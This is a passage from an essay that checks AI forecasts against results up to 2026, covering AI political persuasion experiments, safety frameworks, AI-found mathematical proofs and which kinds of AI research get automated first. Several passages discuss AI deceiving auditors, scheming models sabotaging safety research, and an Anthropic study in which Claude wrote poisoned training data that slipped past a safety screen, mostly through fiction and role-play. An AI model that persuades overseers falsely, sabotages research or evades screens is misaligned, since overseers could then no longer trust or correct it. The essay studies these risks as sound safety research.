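*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, AI moved their opinions by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

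The methods that worked best were only partly the ones Kokotajlo had worried about. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect by 27% compared with simply telling them to be persuasive. Giving them personal information helped much less, adding under half a point, though he had imagined in his essay tools that would exploit detailed knowledge of their targets.

The researchers also tried something close to the propaganda training in the 2021 scenario. They trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, then had the AI send the reply with the highest score. This increased persuasion modestly, by 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. It also made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

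Persuasive models were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a side effect of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

Getting someone to act is also different from changing their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions, which they could sign with their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and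 the fact-heavy approach did worst of the eight strategies in the second experiment. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, whereas it changed opinions mostly among those who did not.

By this first measure, persuasive AI had clearly arrived by early 2025. This is a weak success for the two forecasters, because neither said how large a shift would count. The size of the shift also doesn't show clearly when persuasive AI arrived. In the 2025 experiments, just reading a 200-word AI-written message moved opinions by about seven points, so a forecaster with a low enough threshold could say that persuasion arrived as soon as models could write a decent newspaper column.

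### Debaters and fundraisers

Comparing models with people gives a clearer standard. In *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that a language model was more persuasive than people who were paid extra for success. But those people were ordinary online workers, so beating them falls short of "superhuman" persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that set AI against much stronger opponents, with 18,978 typed conversations. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed opinions compared with a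 neutral chat, in points on the same 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | People | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for every debater and online worker, and none was higher than the AI's average.

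Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI may be using ordinary persuasion and simply typing much faster than people. This distinction matters little for text messages, because AI will always be able to type faster. It matters more for speech, where people can make a point much faster than they can type it and listeners can absorb only a limited amount. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test spoken conversation. Their human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

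The AI's lead was larger when money was involved. In the last experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children asked participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. For this experiment, the researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked better in the petition experiments than general facts about an issue.

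Little of this lasted. In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. When the participants in the charity experiment received another £1, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than the others.

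AI was already more persuasive than the experts when the first of these experiments began in October 2025, so it may have surpassed them earlier. In the earlier experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than the coached debaters did later. That comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed.

Altman therefore seems to have been right about the order, at least for typed conversations between strangers. AI is still worse than people at many things, including simple physical tasks, so it does not yet have superhuman general intelligence. Until it does, nobody can say whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" general intelligence.

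However, the forecast was nearly certain to be right about the order, because an AI system that was superhuman at everything would also be superhuman at persuasion. Comparing persuasion with another single skill is more informative. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, three months before the first experiment with elite debaters. The two skills arrived at roughly the same time, which gives little support to the idea that persuasion would be unusually early.

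### Influence outside the laboratory

The 2021 scenario was mostly about the third measure, and it did badly on it. Asked to grade the scenario in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda. Some had appeared, but less than he had feared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which otherwise praises the scenario highly, also counts propaganda among its misses. The scenario also predicted that the Internet would split into four territories, which did not happen.

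Useful AI assistants, by contrast, arrived roughly on schedule. The scenario placed them after AI propaganda, so if propaganda on that scale does come, the forecast will have had the order wrong. If it never comes, the forecast was wrong about direction in the simpler sense that it predicted something that didn't happen.

Kokotajlo is not sure he was wrong, though. He told Collier that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anybody noticing, or small enough to ignore. The people who run networks of fake accounts know more but don't publish their results. The platforms probably have useful data too, but Collier notes that Twitter doesn't share it.

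AI companies can see some influence campaigns directly. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a statement about its safety rules, OpenAI wrote that it investigates misuse of its products, including by detecting and disrupting influence operations. But it can report only the campaigns it catches, which may be less skilled than the rest, and it can't see campaigns that use other companies' models.

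Even a complete list of campaigns would not settle whether AI persuasion arrived early. Operators can use AI to write or forge material cheaply without relying on its skill at argument, and the number of posts or articles they publish doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

AI could beat champion debaters and still have little effect on a country. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of adults to have a long conversation with a chatbot, and each of them shifts by 12.9 points. The national average would move by about a quarter of a point. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, about 0.04 points would remain several months later. Doubling the number of people reached would help as much as doubling the persuasiveness, but reach is harder to increase. People in the debater experiments talked for a median of 14 minutes, but they were paid to take part, and few voters would spend that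 long discussing housing policy with a stranger's chatbot.

Kokotajlo usually attributes the miss to governments and political campaigns adopting the technology more slowly than he had feared, although he now doubts this. Another possible reason is that large technology companies became less willing to take sides openly. Collier suspects that models are hard to tilt politically because developers train them on much the same texts.

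Some of these obstacles could weaken. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and they don't know whether repeated conversations would add up to a lasting effect. The prediction for 2024 was probably wrong about timing, but it is too early to say whether it was wrong about direction.

### A capability without an agreed test

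In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tried to settle such questions by defining four levels of persuasion, based on the kind of human persuasion a model could match.

| Level | What the model's persuasion can match |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Enough to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

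The experiments put AI above the middle of the medium level, since it easily beat random online workers. It is nowhere near critical, because only 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, and they had nothing to lose by changing their answer. Whether it reaches high is harder to judge. A world champion debater is much more persuasive than a random person but is not a country-wide change agent, so the strongest experimental result falls between medium and high. This could have mattered a great deal, because OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place.

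The question never came up, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, six months before the first experiment with debaters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which it failed. It likely failed the last one, since public opinion usually shifts slowly and can shift back.

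OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labeling where content came from. It would rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse instead of tracking the risk. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), took the change to mean that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

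Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to the dangerous capabilities in its safety framework. The category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind argued that because AI is becoming part of everyday life, developers need to know that nobody can misuse it in this way. The April 2026 version of the framework kept the category, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

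The two companies disagree mainly about what a safety framework is for, and less about the evidence. OpenAI reserves its framework for sudden catastrophes that it can measure in advance. Google DeepMind (2026) included a danger it was still working out how to measure, and calls the new threshold "exploratory". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes its researchers' tests, which covered conversations about public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The tests recorded how often a model used manipulative tactics as well as whether people changed their beliefs or decisions. This separates manipulation from honest argument, which the debater experiments did not try to do. But the threshold's definition doesn't specify how large a "substantial" change is, so two forecasters could agree on every result and still disagree about whether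 the threshold had been crossed.

For alignment, the most important people to protect from persuasion are those who oversee AI systems. Survey participants are a poor guide to how well overseers would resist it, since an auditor can spend hours checking claims and knows that the system may be misleading. Still, it is worrying that in the debater experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Forecasters could usefully estimate when an AI system will be able to convince experienced auditors, given a day and their usual tools, that a program with a planted flaw is safe.

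## Which kinds of research AI automates first

A persuasive AI system might convince an auditor to approve a flawed program, but it can't get a false theorem past a sound proof checker. Mathematics is also the research field where AI has most clearly exceeded forecasts. People planning for alignment care more about research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safe. Results in both are harder to check than proofs, and much depends on which of the two AI speeds up first.

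### Two Millennium Prize problems in three months

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By the middle of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the other six, or "substantially assist" in solving it. The median expert gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter putting it below 30%.

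The first solution to one of the six open Millennium Prize problems came in September 2026. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an internal AI system, that it can. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set the system to work on all six problems. It began with about 100 agents and ended with as many as 10,000 at once. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and took about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, so even people who could use the unreleased model had not expected the result.

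On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

A straight line between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in mid-2038, a signed error of about −12 years. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had erred in the same direction, by 33 years for mathematical research in general. The panel's forecast could still have been reasonable, because events with a 10% chance do happen. Like the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, the two solutions are also not independent pieces of evidence against the panel.

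The panel's question might still resolve as "No" for 2027. A "Yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that somebody has found a solution. If people used AI to find it, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Under its rules, the institute must wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and it may be slow to comment before then.

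### How much of the work AI did alone

Metaculus (2024) asked a stricter question about when an AI system "operating independently" would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, and Metaculus accepts that the system worked independently, that forecast will have been about eight years too late.

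Whether the system worked independently is disputed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarizes the complaint of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI started its own attempt after hearing rumors that Millennium problems had been solved. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of Codex helped improve its models. Just knowing that a problem is within reach also helps a laboratory decide where to spend millions of dollars on computing power.

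The Riemann proof needed much more human help than most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison of the two: most of the OpenAI results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. So by late 2026 AI could do a good deal of mathematical research almost unaided, but the hardest known result still took an expert working alongside it. A forecast about "mathematical research" needs to specify which of these it covers.

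### What a proof checker settles

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

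It took volunteers one day to verify. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had already vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
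4. **The proof is valid.** Several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft had no formal version, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Experts can take months to resolve a disagreement about such a draft.

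Quick checking also helps during the search, as automatic tests do in programming. But a proof checker doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects that it will take years to distill the ideas in the Riemann proof. A checker also doesn't help anyone choose a question. The Clay Mathematics Institute had already done that in 2000, when it listed the problems and said exactly what would count as a solution. AI researchers rarely get a question with such an exact standard for solving it.

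### Coders before researchers

AI 2027, the scenario that Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025, divides the automation of AI research into stages. The first is a "superhuman coder", which can do all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineers, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The scenario reaches this stage in March 2027. It reaches the next, a "superhuman AI researcher", about five months later. This system can also do everything else the best researchers do, such as deciding which experiments to run. An accompanying forecast estimated that the coder would speed up AI research by a factor of about five, and the researcher by a factor of about 25.

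AI can't automate all of a researcher's work before it automates coding, because coding is part of that work. This order is true by definition, like Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion would precede superhuman intelligence, so it deserves no credit as a forecast. The real prediction is the gap of only five months between the two stages. If choosing good experiments turns out to be much harder than writing code, the gap could be many years.

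An early 2026 self-assessment of the scenario's predictions for 2025 estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The error was almost entirely in pace. At 65% speed, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman coder would become about 35, moving its date to March 2028. The gap between coder and researcher would grow from five months to nearly eight.

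The authors' expectations have moved more than this. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put fully automated coding around the start of the 2030s, several years later than in the scenario. In spring 2026, after a run of strong coding results, they moved their dates more than a year earlier. The stages necessarily stayed in the same order throughout.

Other experts were too cautious about coding. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, reaching the 2030 figure about five years early. But one reader pointed out that the test had only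 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved only one, though together they had solved three different problems, so the scores overstate the advance over what AI could already do.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI that codes better may not make research much faster. In a forecasting exercise by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would become three times faster by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

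Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

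Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computers, shows how AI can write most of the code without making research much faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that AI accelerates and *k* is how many times faster that share becomes. If coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would make the project only about 1.7 times faster, because the other 60% takes as long as before. To make research three times faster, AI has to accelerate at least two-thirds of the work, and a tenfold speed-up requires at least nine-tenths. The formula underestimates the speed-up if faster coding lets researchers reorganize the rest of their work, for example by running many small experiments instead of one large one, and overestimates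 it if they use the time they save to check the AI's code.

On November 29 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report when he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements may cover different periods, since the company released more models in between. Both could also be true of the same period if progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, because AI might then be contributing a great deal while only just keeping the trend steady. An index that rises at a constant rate would look the same whether AI had prevented a slowdown or had made no difference.

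"A major factor" is also too vague to compare with a threefold speed-up. The October report is better evidence because it is based on measurements, and so far it fits the panels' cautious forecasts. But it is weak evidence about 2029, especially since experts have been too cautious about coding, the part of the work that is easiest to measure.

### Ten areas of research and seven factors

Forecasts like these treat AI research as one activity. In 2026 Jan Wehner, an AI safety researcher, tried to predict the order in which AI would speed up different areas of it tenfold. A tenfold speed-up means that AI helps an area make as much progress in one year as it would in ten years with today's tools.

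Wehner imagines two worlds to explain why the order matters. In both, AI becomes useful for research in 2030, but its effects come in a different order. In the first, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, and models improve as much in one year as they did between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research depends on new concepts and has few clear signs of success, so it gets a similar boost only in 2032, when it is already far behind. In the second world, AI is useful across AI research in 2030, but capabilities research barely speeds up because it is short of computing power. Safety researchers solve key problems that year, so the solutions are ready when capabilities research accelerates in 2032.

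To estimate which world is more likely, Wehner rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, from 1 (hard to automate) to 10 (easy). The ratings combine Wehner's own judgments with those of three AI models. An area's score is the weighted average of its ratings:

score = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the rating on a factor and *wᵢ* is the factor's weight. The averages and the last column in this table are calculated from Wehner's numbers.

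| Factor (a high rating means easier to automate) | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labor more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
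| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| All factors | 8.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 | +1.24 |

The two most heavily weighted factors, how easily researchers can check their results and how much a shortage of computing power limits them, nearly cancel out. Capabilities researchers can usually tell whether an idea worked because a measured score improves, but they often have to wait for computing power, so extra labor helps them less. Extra labor helps safety researchers more, since they wait less for computing power, but they have more trouble telling whether an idea worked. Most of the lead for capabilities research therefore comes from several less heavily weighted factors that all favor it.

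### What happens when one weight changes

Wehner spent about a week on the model and says its conclusions are sensitive to the weights. The next table shows the results when the weight on computing power doubles from 2.5 to 5 and everything else stays the same.

| Area | Type | Wehner's score | Score with the weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) | capabilities | 7.3 | 7.2 |
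| Efficiency of training and running models | capabilities | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Generating and selecting training data | capabilities | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Post-training (refining a model after its initial training) | capabilities | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | safety | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| AI control (using a model safely even if it is misaligned) | safety | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Interpretability | safety | 5.5 | 6.1 |
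| Pre-training algorithms (for the initial training) | capabilities | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) | safety | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Alignment theory | safety | 4.0 | 5.4 |

Four of the five capabilities areas come before every safety area with Wehner's weights, but only two do with the new weight. Dangerous-capability tests, control and interpretability all move ahead of post-training and data generation, and the two groups' averages become nearly equal, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. The higher weight is plausible, given that Google DeepMind credited computing power for its best result in October.

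Setting the weight on feedback to zero has a similar effect, shrinking the lead for capabilities from 1.24 points to 0.08. Scaffolding still comes first in both tests, which makes its first place the model's most reliable prediction. The order below it is much less certain, because efficiency stays second when the weight on computing power doubles but drops to fifth without the feedback factor, behind dangerous-capability tests, control and data generation.

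A more basic problem is that a weighted average lets a high rating on one factor make up for a low rating on another. Alignment theory's perfect 10 for not needing computing power supplies almost three-quarters of its total. But plentiful AI labor is of little use to a theorist who can't tell good theories from bad ones. Alignment theory's score probably jumps when the weight doubles only because of the averaging, and its real outlook may be worse than the original 4.0.

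### Objections to the ratings

One commenter on the model thought that Wehner was wrong to score the two kinds of research almost the same on task length. Capabilities researchers have to run week-long tests, or find a cheap substitute, to learn whether a change has made an AI system better at week-long tasks. This testing gets slower and more expensive as models improve, but many safety experiments would still work with tasks that take minutes or hours.

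The commenter allowed for two exceptions. Researchers who make training cheaper can hold a model's ability constant, so they don't need to measure it. Pre-training researchers have a good substitute in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On reflection, the commenter decided that the point was about feedback. That makes it more damaging, because feedback has two and a half times the weight of task length. If the feedback ratings for post-training and data generation each fell by three points, both would score about 5.3 and drop below dangerous-capability tests, control and interpretability.

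However, short safety experiments are often short because the decisive experiment would be too dangerous to run. Safety researchers want to know whether a system behaves well because it shares human goals or because it is waiting until it can take over. The direct test would be to give it enough power to take over and see what it does. As the commenter acknowledged, researchers have to use substitutes, and many of those are quick. An AI system could run thousands of them without bringing researchers much closer to the answer.

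Another commenter objected to the model's assumption that capabilities research needs little creativity. That assumption may hold for improving today's language models, but the biggest advances came from new ideas, such as the transformer (the design that language models are built on) and OpenAI's early experiments with making models much larger. Wehner agreed that the forecast becomes less relevant if advanced AI requires another change of this kind. But giving capabilities research the same rating as safety research for dependence on insight would reduce its lead only modestly, from 1.24 points to 0.86.

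The risk of scheming, in which a misaligned AI deliberately sabotages the research it is doing, affects the result even less. A commenter argued that AI systems will either scheme or not, so a forecaster should consider the two cases separately rather than average them. Removing the factor, which represents the case without scheming, still leaves capabilities ahead by 0.94 points. But if systems do scheme, a low weight understates the problem, because sabotage could make automated safety research worthless however well it scored on the other factors.

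Wehner also accepted a suggestion from a reader, Ben West, to consider whether an area benefits from large quantities of mediocre work. A thousand mediocre ideas for pre-training are nearly useless, but a thousand mediocre attempts by an AI to hide a flaw in a program could be valuable to people who work on control, even if the attempts would fool only amateurs. Large quantities of mediocre work would help dangerous-capability tests and control, the two safety areas that already score best, as well as data generation on the capabilities side.

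### Changing the order

Wehner proposes two ways to move toward the world in which safety research comes first. One is to slow the automation of capabilities research through regulation or by persuading companies to be careful. The other, which Wehner considers more practical because outsiders can do much of it, is to speed up safety research. The proposals include:

- building tools and research pipelines now, so that better models can be plugged in later
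- turning safety problems into measurable ones, for instance with models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave and with simulated contests between attackers and defenders
- writing detailed research proposals, so that AI has less need for original ideas
- getting safety organizations to adopt AI tools early
- giving safety researchers a new model first, perhaps for a month, and reserving a share of computing power for them
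- investing in control and alignment to reduce the danger of scheming
- speeding up abilities that help safety most, such as forecasting and philosophical reasoning
- creating a benchmark for automated safety research
- publishing notes, failed experiments and recorded discussions as training data.

The model gives some idea of how much these measures could achieve. If safety research caught up completely on feedback, almost the whole lead for capabilities would disappear. But its average feedback rating would have to rise from 3.4 to 7.5, which would be hard because the field's central question has no direct test. Catching up completely on data would close only 0.08 points of the lead, so by Wehner's weights, publishing more notes would hardly matter. A month of early access is also short compared with the two-year gap in the first imagined world, although with a tenfold speed-up it would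 be worth ten months of work at the old pace.

Wehner is most enthusiastic about building the tools, but these tools could also speed up capabilities research. Software that lets agents design, run and analyze experiments on language models works much the same way whether the aim is to make a model safer or more powerful. Safety-specific measures, such as tests for deception, carry less of this risk.

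### AI doing alignment research in 2026

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) provides some direct evidence of what AI can contribute. The researchers told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, a job that safety researchers would otherwise do by hand. They let Claude practice against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

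This is useful safety research because it exposed a weakness in a method that developers might otherwise have trusted. The task also suited AI unusually well, because Claude could quickly check whether its data had passed the screen, could easily try again after a failure, and needed to succeed only once. It is more like searching for a proof than like most alignment research, and it is close to control and dangerous-capability tests, where Wehner expected safety research to speed up first.

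Results are weaker where the work depends on judgment. Greenblatt's agents ran small safety projects but sometimes treated bad results as good, and METR's staff rated the best models only "borderline above the bar" at designing new tests. Both are weaknesses in judging research quality, which no proof checker can assess for an alignment project. In the Anthropic experiment, people chose the question and decided what would count as success. They would also have to judge whether a screen that blocks Claude's stories would block data from a system trying to corrupt its successor.

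## What the cases share, and how to forecast an order

Forecasters from 1967 to 2026 used different methods, and scorers graded them by different standards, so any comparison of their errors is rough. In the table, a minus sign means most developments came earlier than forecast, and a plus sign means most came later.

| Forecasts | Domain | Main error | Sign | Order kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | technology in general | too many events predicted; some late, some never | + | no test possible |
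| Japanese surveys, from 1971 | technology in general | direction, for up to 30% of topics | mixed; − in biology | mostly, for dates ten years apart |
| Bryce database, 2018 | technology, energy, economy | event had not happened | balanced | not tested |
| Army study, 1990s forecasts | ground warfare | system did not exist by 2020 | not measured | not tested |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | occupations | order | no dates | no, between manual and desk work |
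| Machine-learning researchers, 2016 | AI tasks | timing for software, order once physical tasks count | − | 0.87 among six arrivals, 0.33 overall |
| 2022 tournament | AI test scores | timing | − | not tested |
| 2022 tournament | climate technology | timing | + | not tested |
| Cotra's ten tasks, 2026 | AI tasks in five fields | timing, if any | − on a generous count | mostly |
| Time-horizon forecasts, 2026 | autonomy in software | timing | mostly − | not tested |
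| Kokotajlo, 2021 | mass AI propaganda | late or never | + if it comes | no, if it comes |
| Expert panel, 2025 | famous mathematics problems | timing | − | not tested |
| AI 2027 | automated AI research | pace | + so far | yes, by definition |

Forecasts were too early in some fields and too late in others, even among the same forecasters in the 2022 tournament. The predicted order was most accurate among similar items, such as the software tasks in the 2016 survey, and least accurate in lists that mixed software with physical work. Japan's experts did order very different technologies fairly well, but only when the forecast dates were far apart.

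A forecaster needs a reason to expect one ability before another, and four rules are plausible. The first abilities to arrive could be those that people find easy, those that a steady trend leads to, those whose results are easy to check, or those that need the least of some general ability.

### What people find easy

The ten milestones from the 2016 survey allow a rough test of the first rule, that machines learn easy things first. Many adults could fold laundry, assemble a LEGO set, work in a shop or write a good school history essay. Very few could win at World Series poker, match the best Putnam entrants, perform surgery or do mathematical research. If the rule held, machines would master all four ordinary tasks before any of the four elite ones. There are 16 ways to pair an ordinary task with an elite one. The order is known for 13 of these pairs, and the rule is right about three,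 all involving the essay. This is much worse than chance, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

AI abilities also differ from human ones in text-only tests. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tested six systems from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions. Two language models rated how heavily each question relied on abilities such as memory, planning and language. A statistical model then estimated each system's level on eight combined abilities from its right and wrong answers.

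The weakest ability was object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. It averaged 0.29 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5.59 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts). Human babies grasp object permanence long before they know many facts. The two scores are only loosely comparable, however, because the same level isn't necessarily equally hard to reach on different abilities. The estimate for object permanence was also the hardest to separate from those for other abilities.

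Human difficulty is a better guide within one kind of work than across different kinds. METR's time horizon relies on this pattern, since AI systems usually fail more often on software tasks that take people longer. AI did not clearly manage the harder task before the easier one in any of Cotra's five fields, but this is only modest evidence because some of the harder tasks nearly include the easier ones.

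### What has a steady trend

Albright attributed the success of early computing forecasts to visible trends. If researchers have measured two abilities for some time, forecasters can extend both trends to estimate when each will arrive and which will come first. The order can depend on the assumed growth rates, though. Suppose ability A has to improve eightfold and doubles every seven months, while ability B has to improve 64-fold and doubles every four months. A arrives after 21 months and B after 24. If B actually doubles every three months, it arrives after 18 months and comes first.

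Errors of this size are common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, assumed that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time would keep doubling every seven months. On that trend, AI systems would complete software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028. The report came out in February, and by May Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours on the same measure.

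The rate of improvement can also change, as it did for the speed of passenger aircraft. Bengio and colleagues cite other historical examples from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The discovery of antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones, and DNA sequencing improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020. Among the OECD's examples, only computer chips kept improving at a similar rate for decades.

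Forecasters also can't apply the rule to anything without a history of measurements. They couldn't use it for FrontierMath in the benchmark's first weeks, and they still can't use it to predict when an AI will be able to organize a wedding. When researchers have measured both abilities for several years, the rule is probably the best place to start.

### What is easy to check

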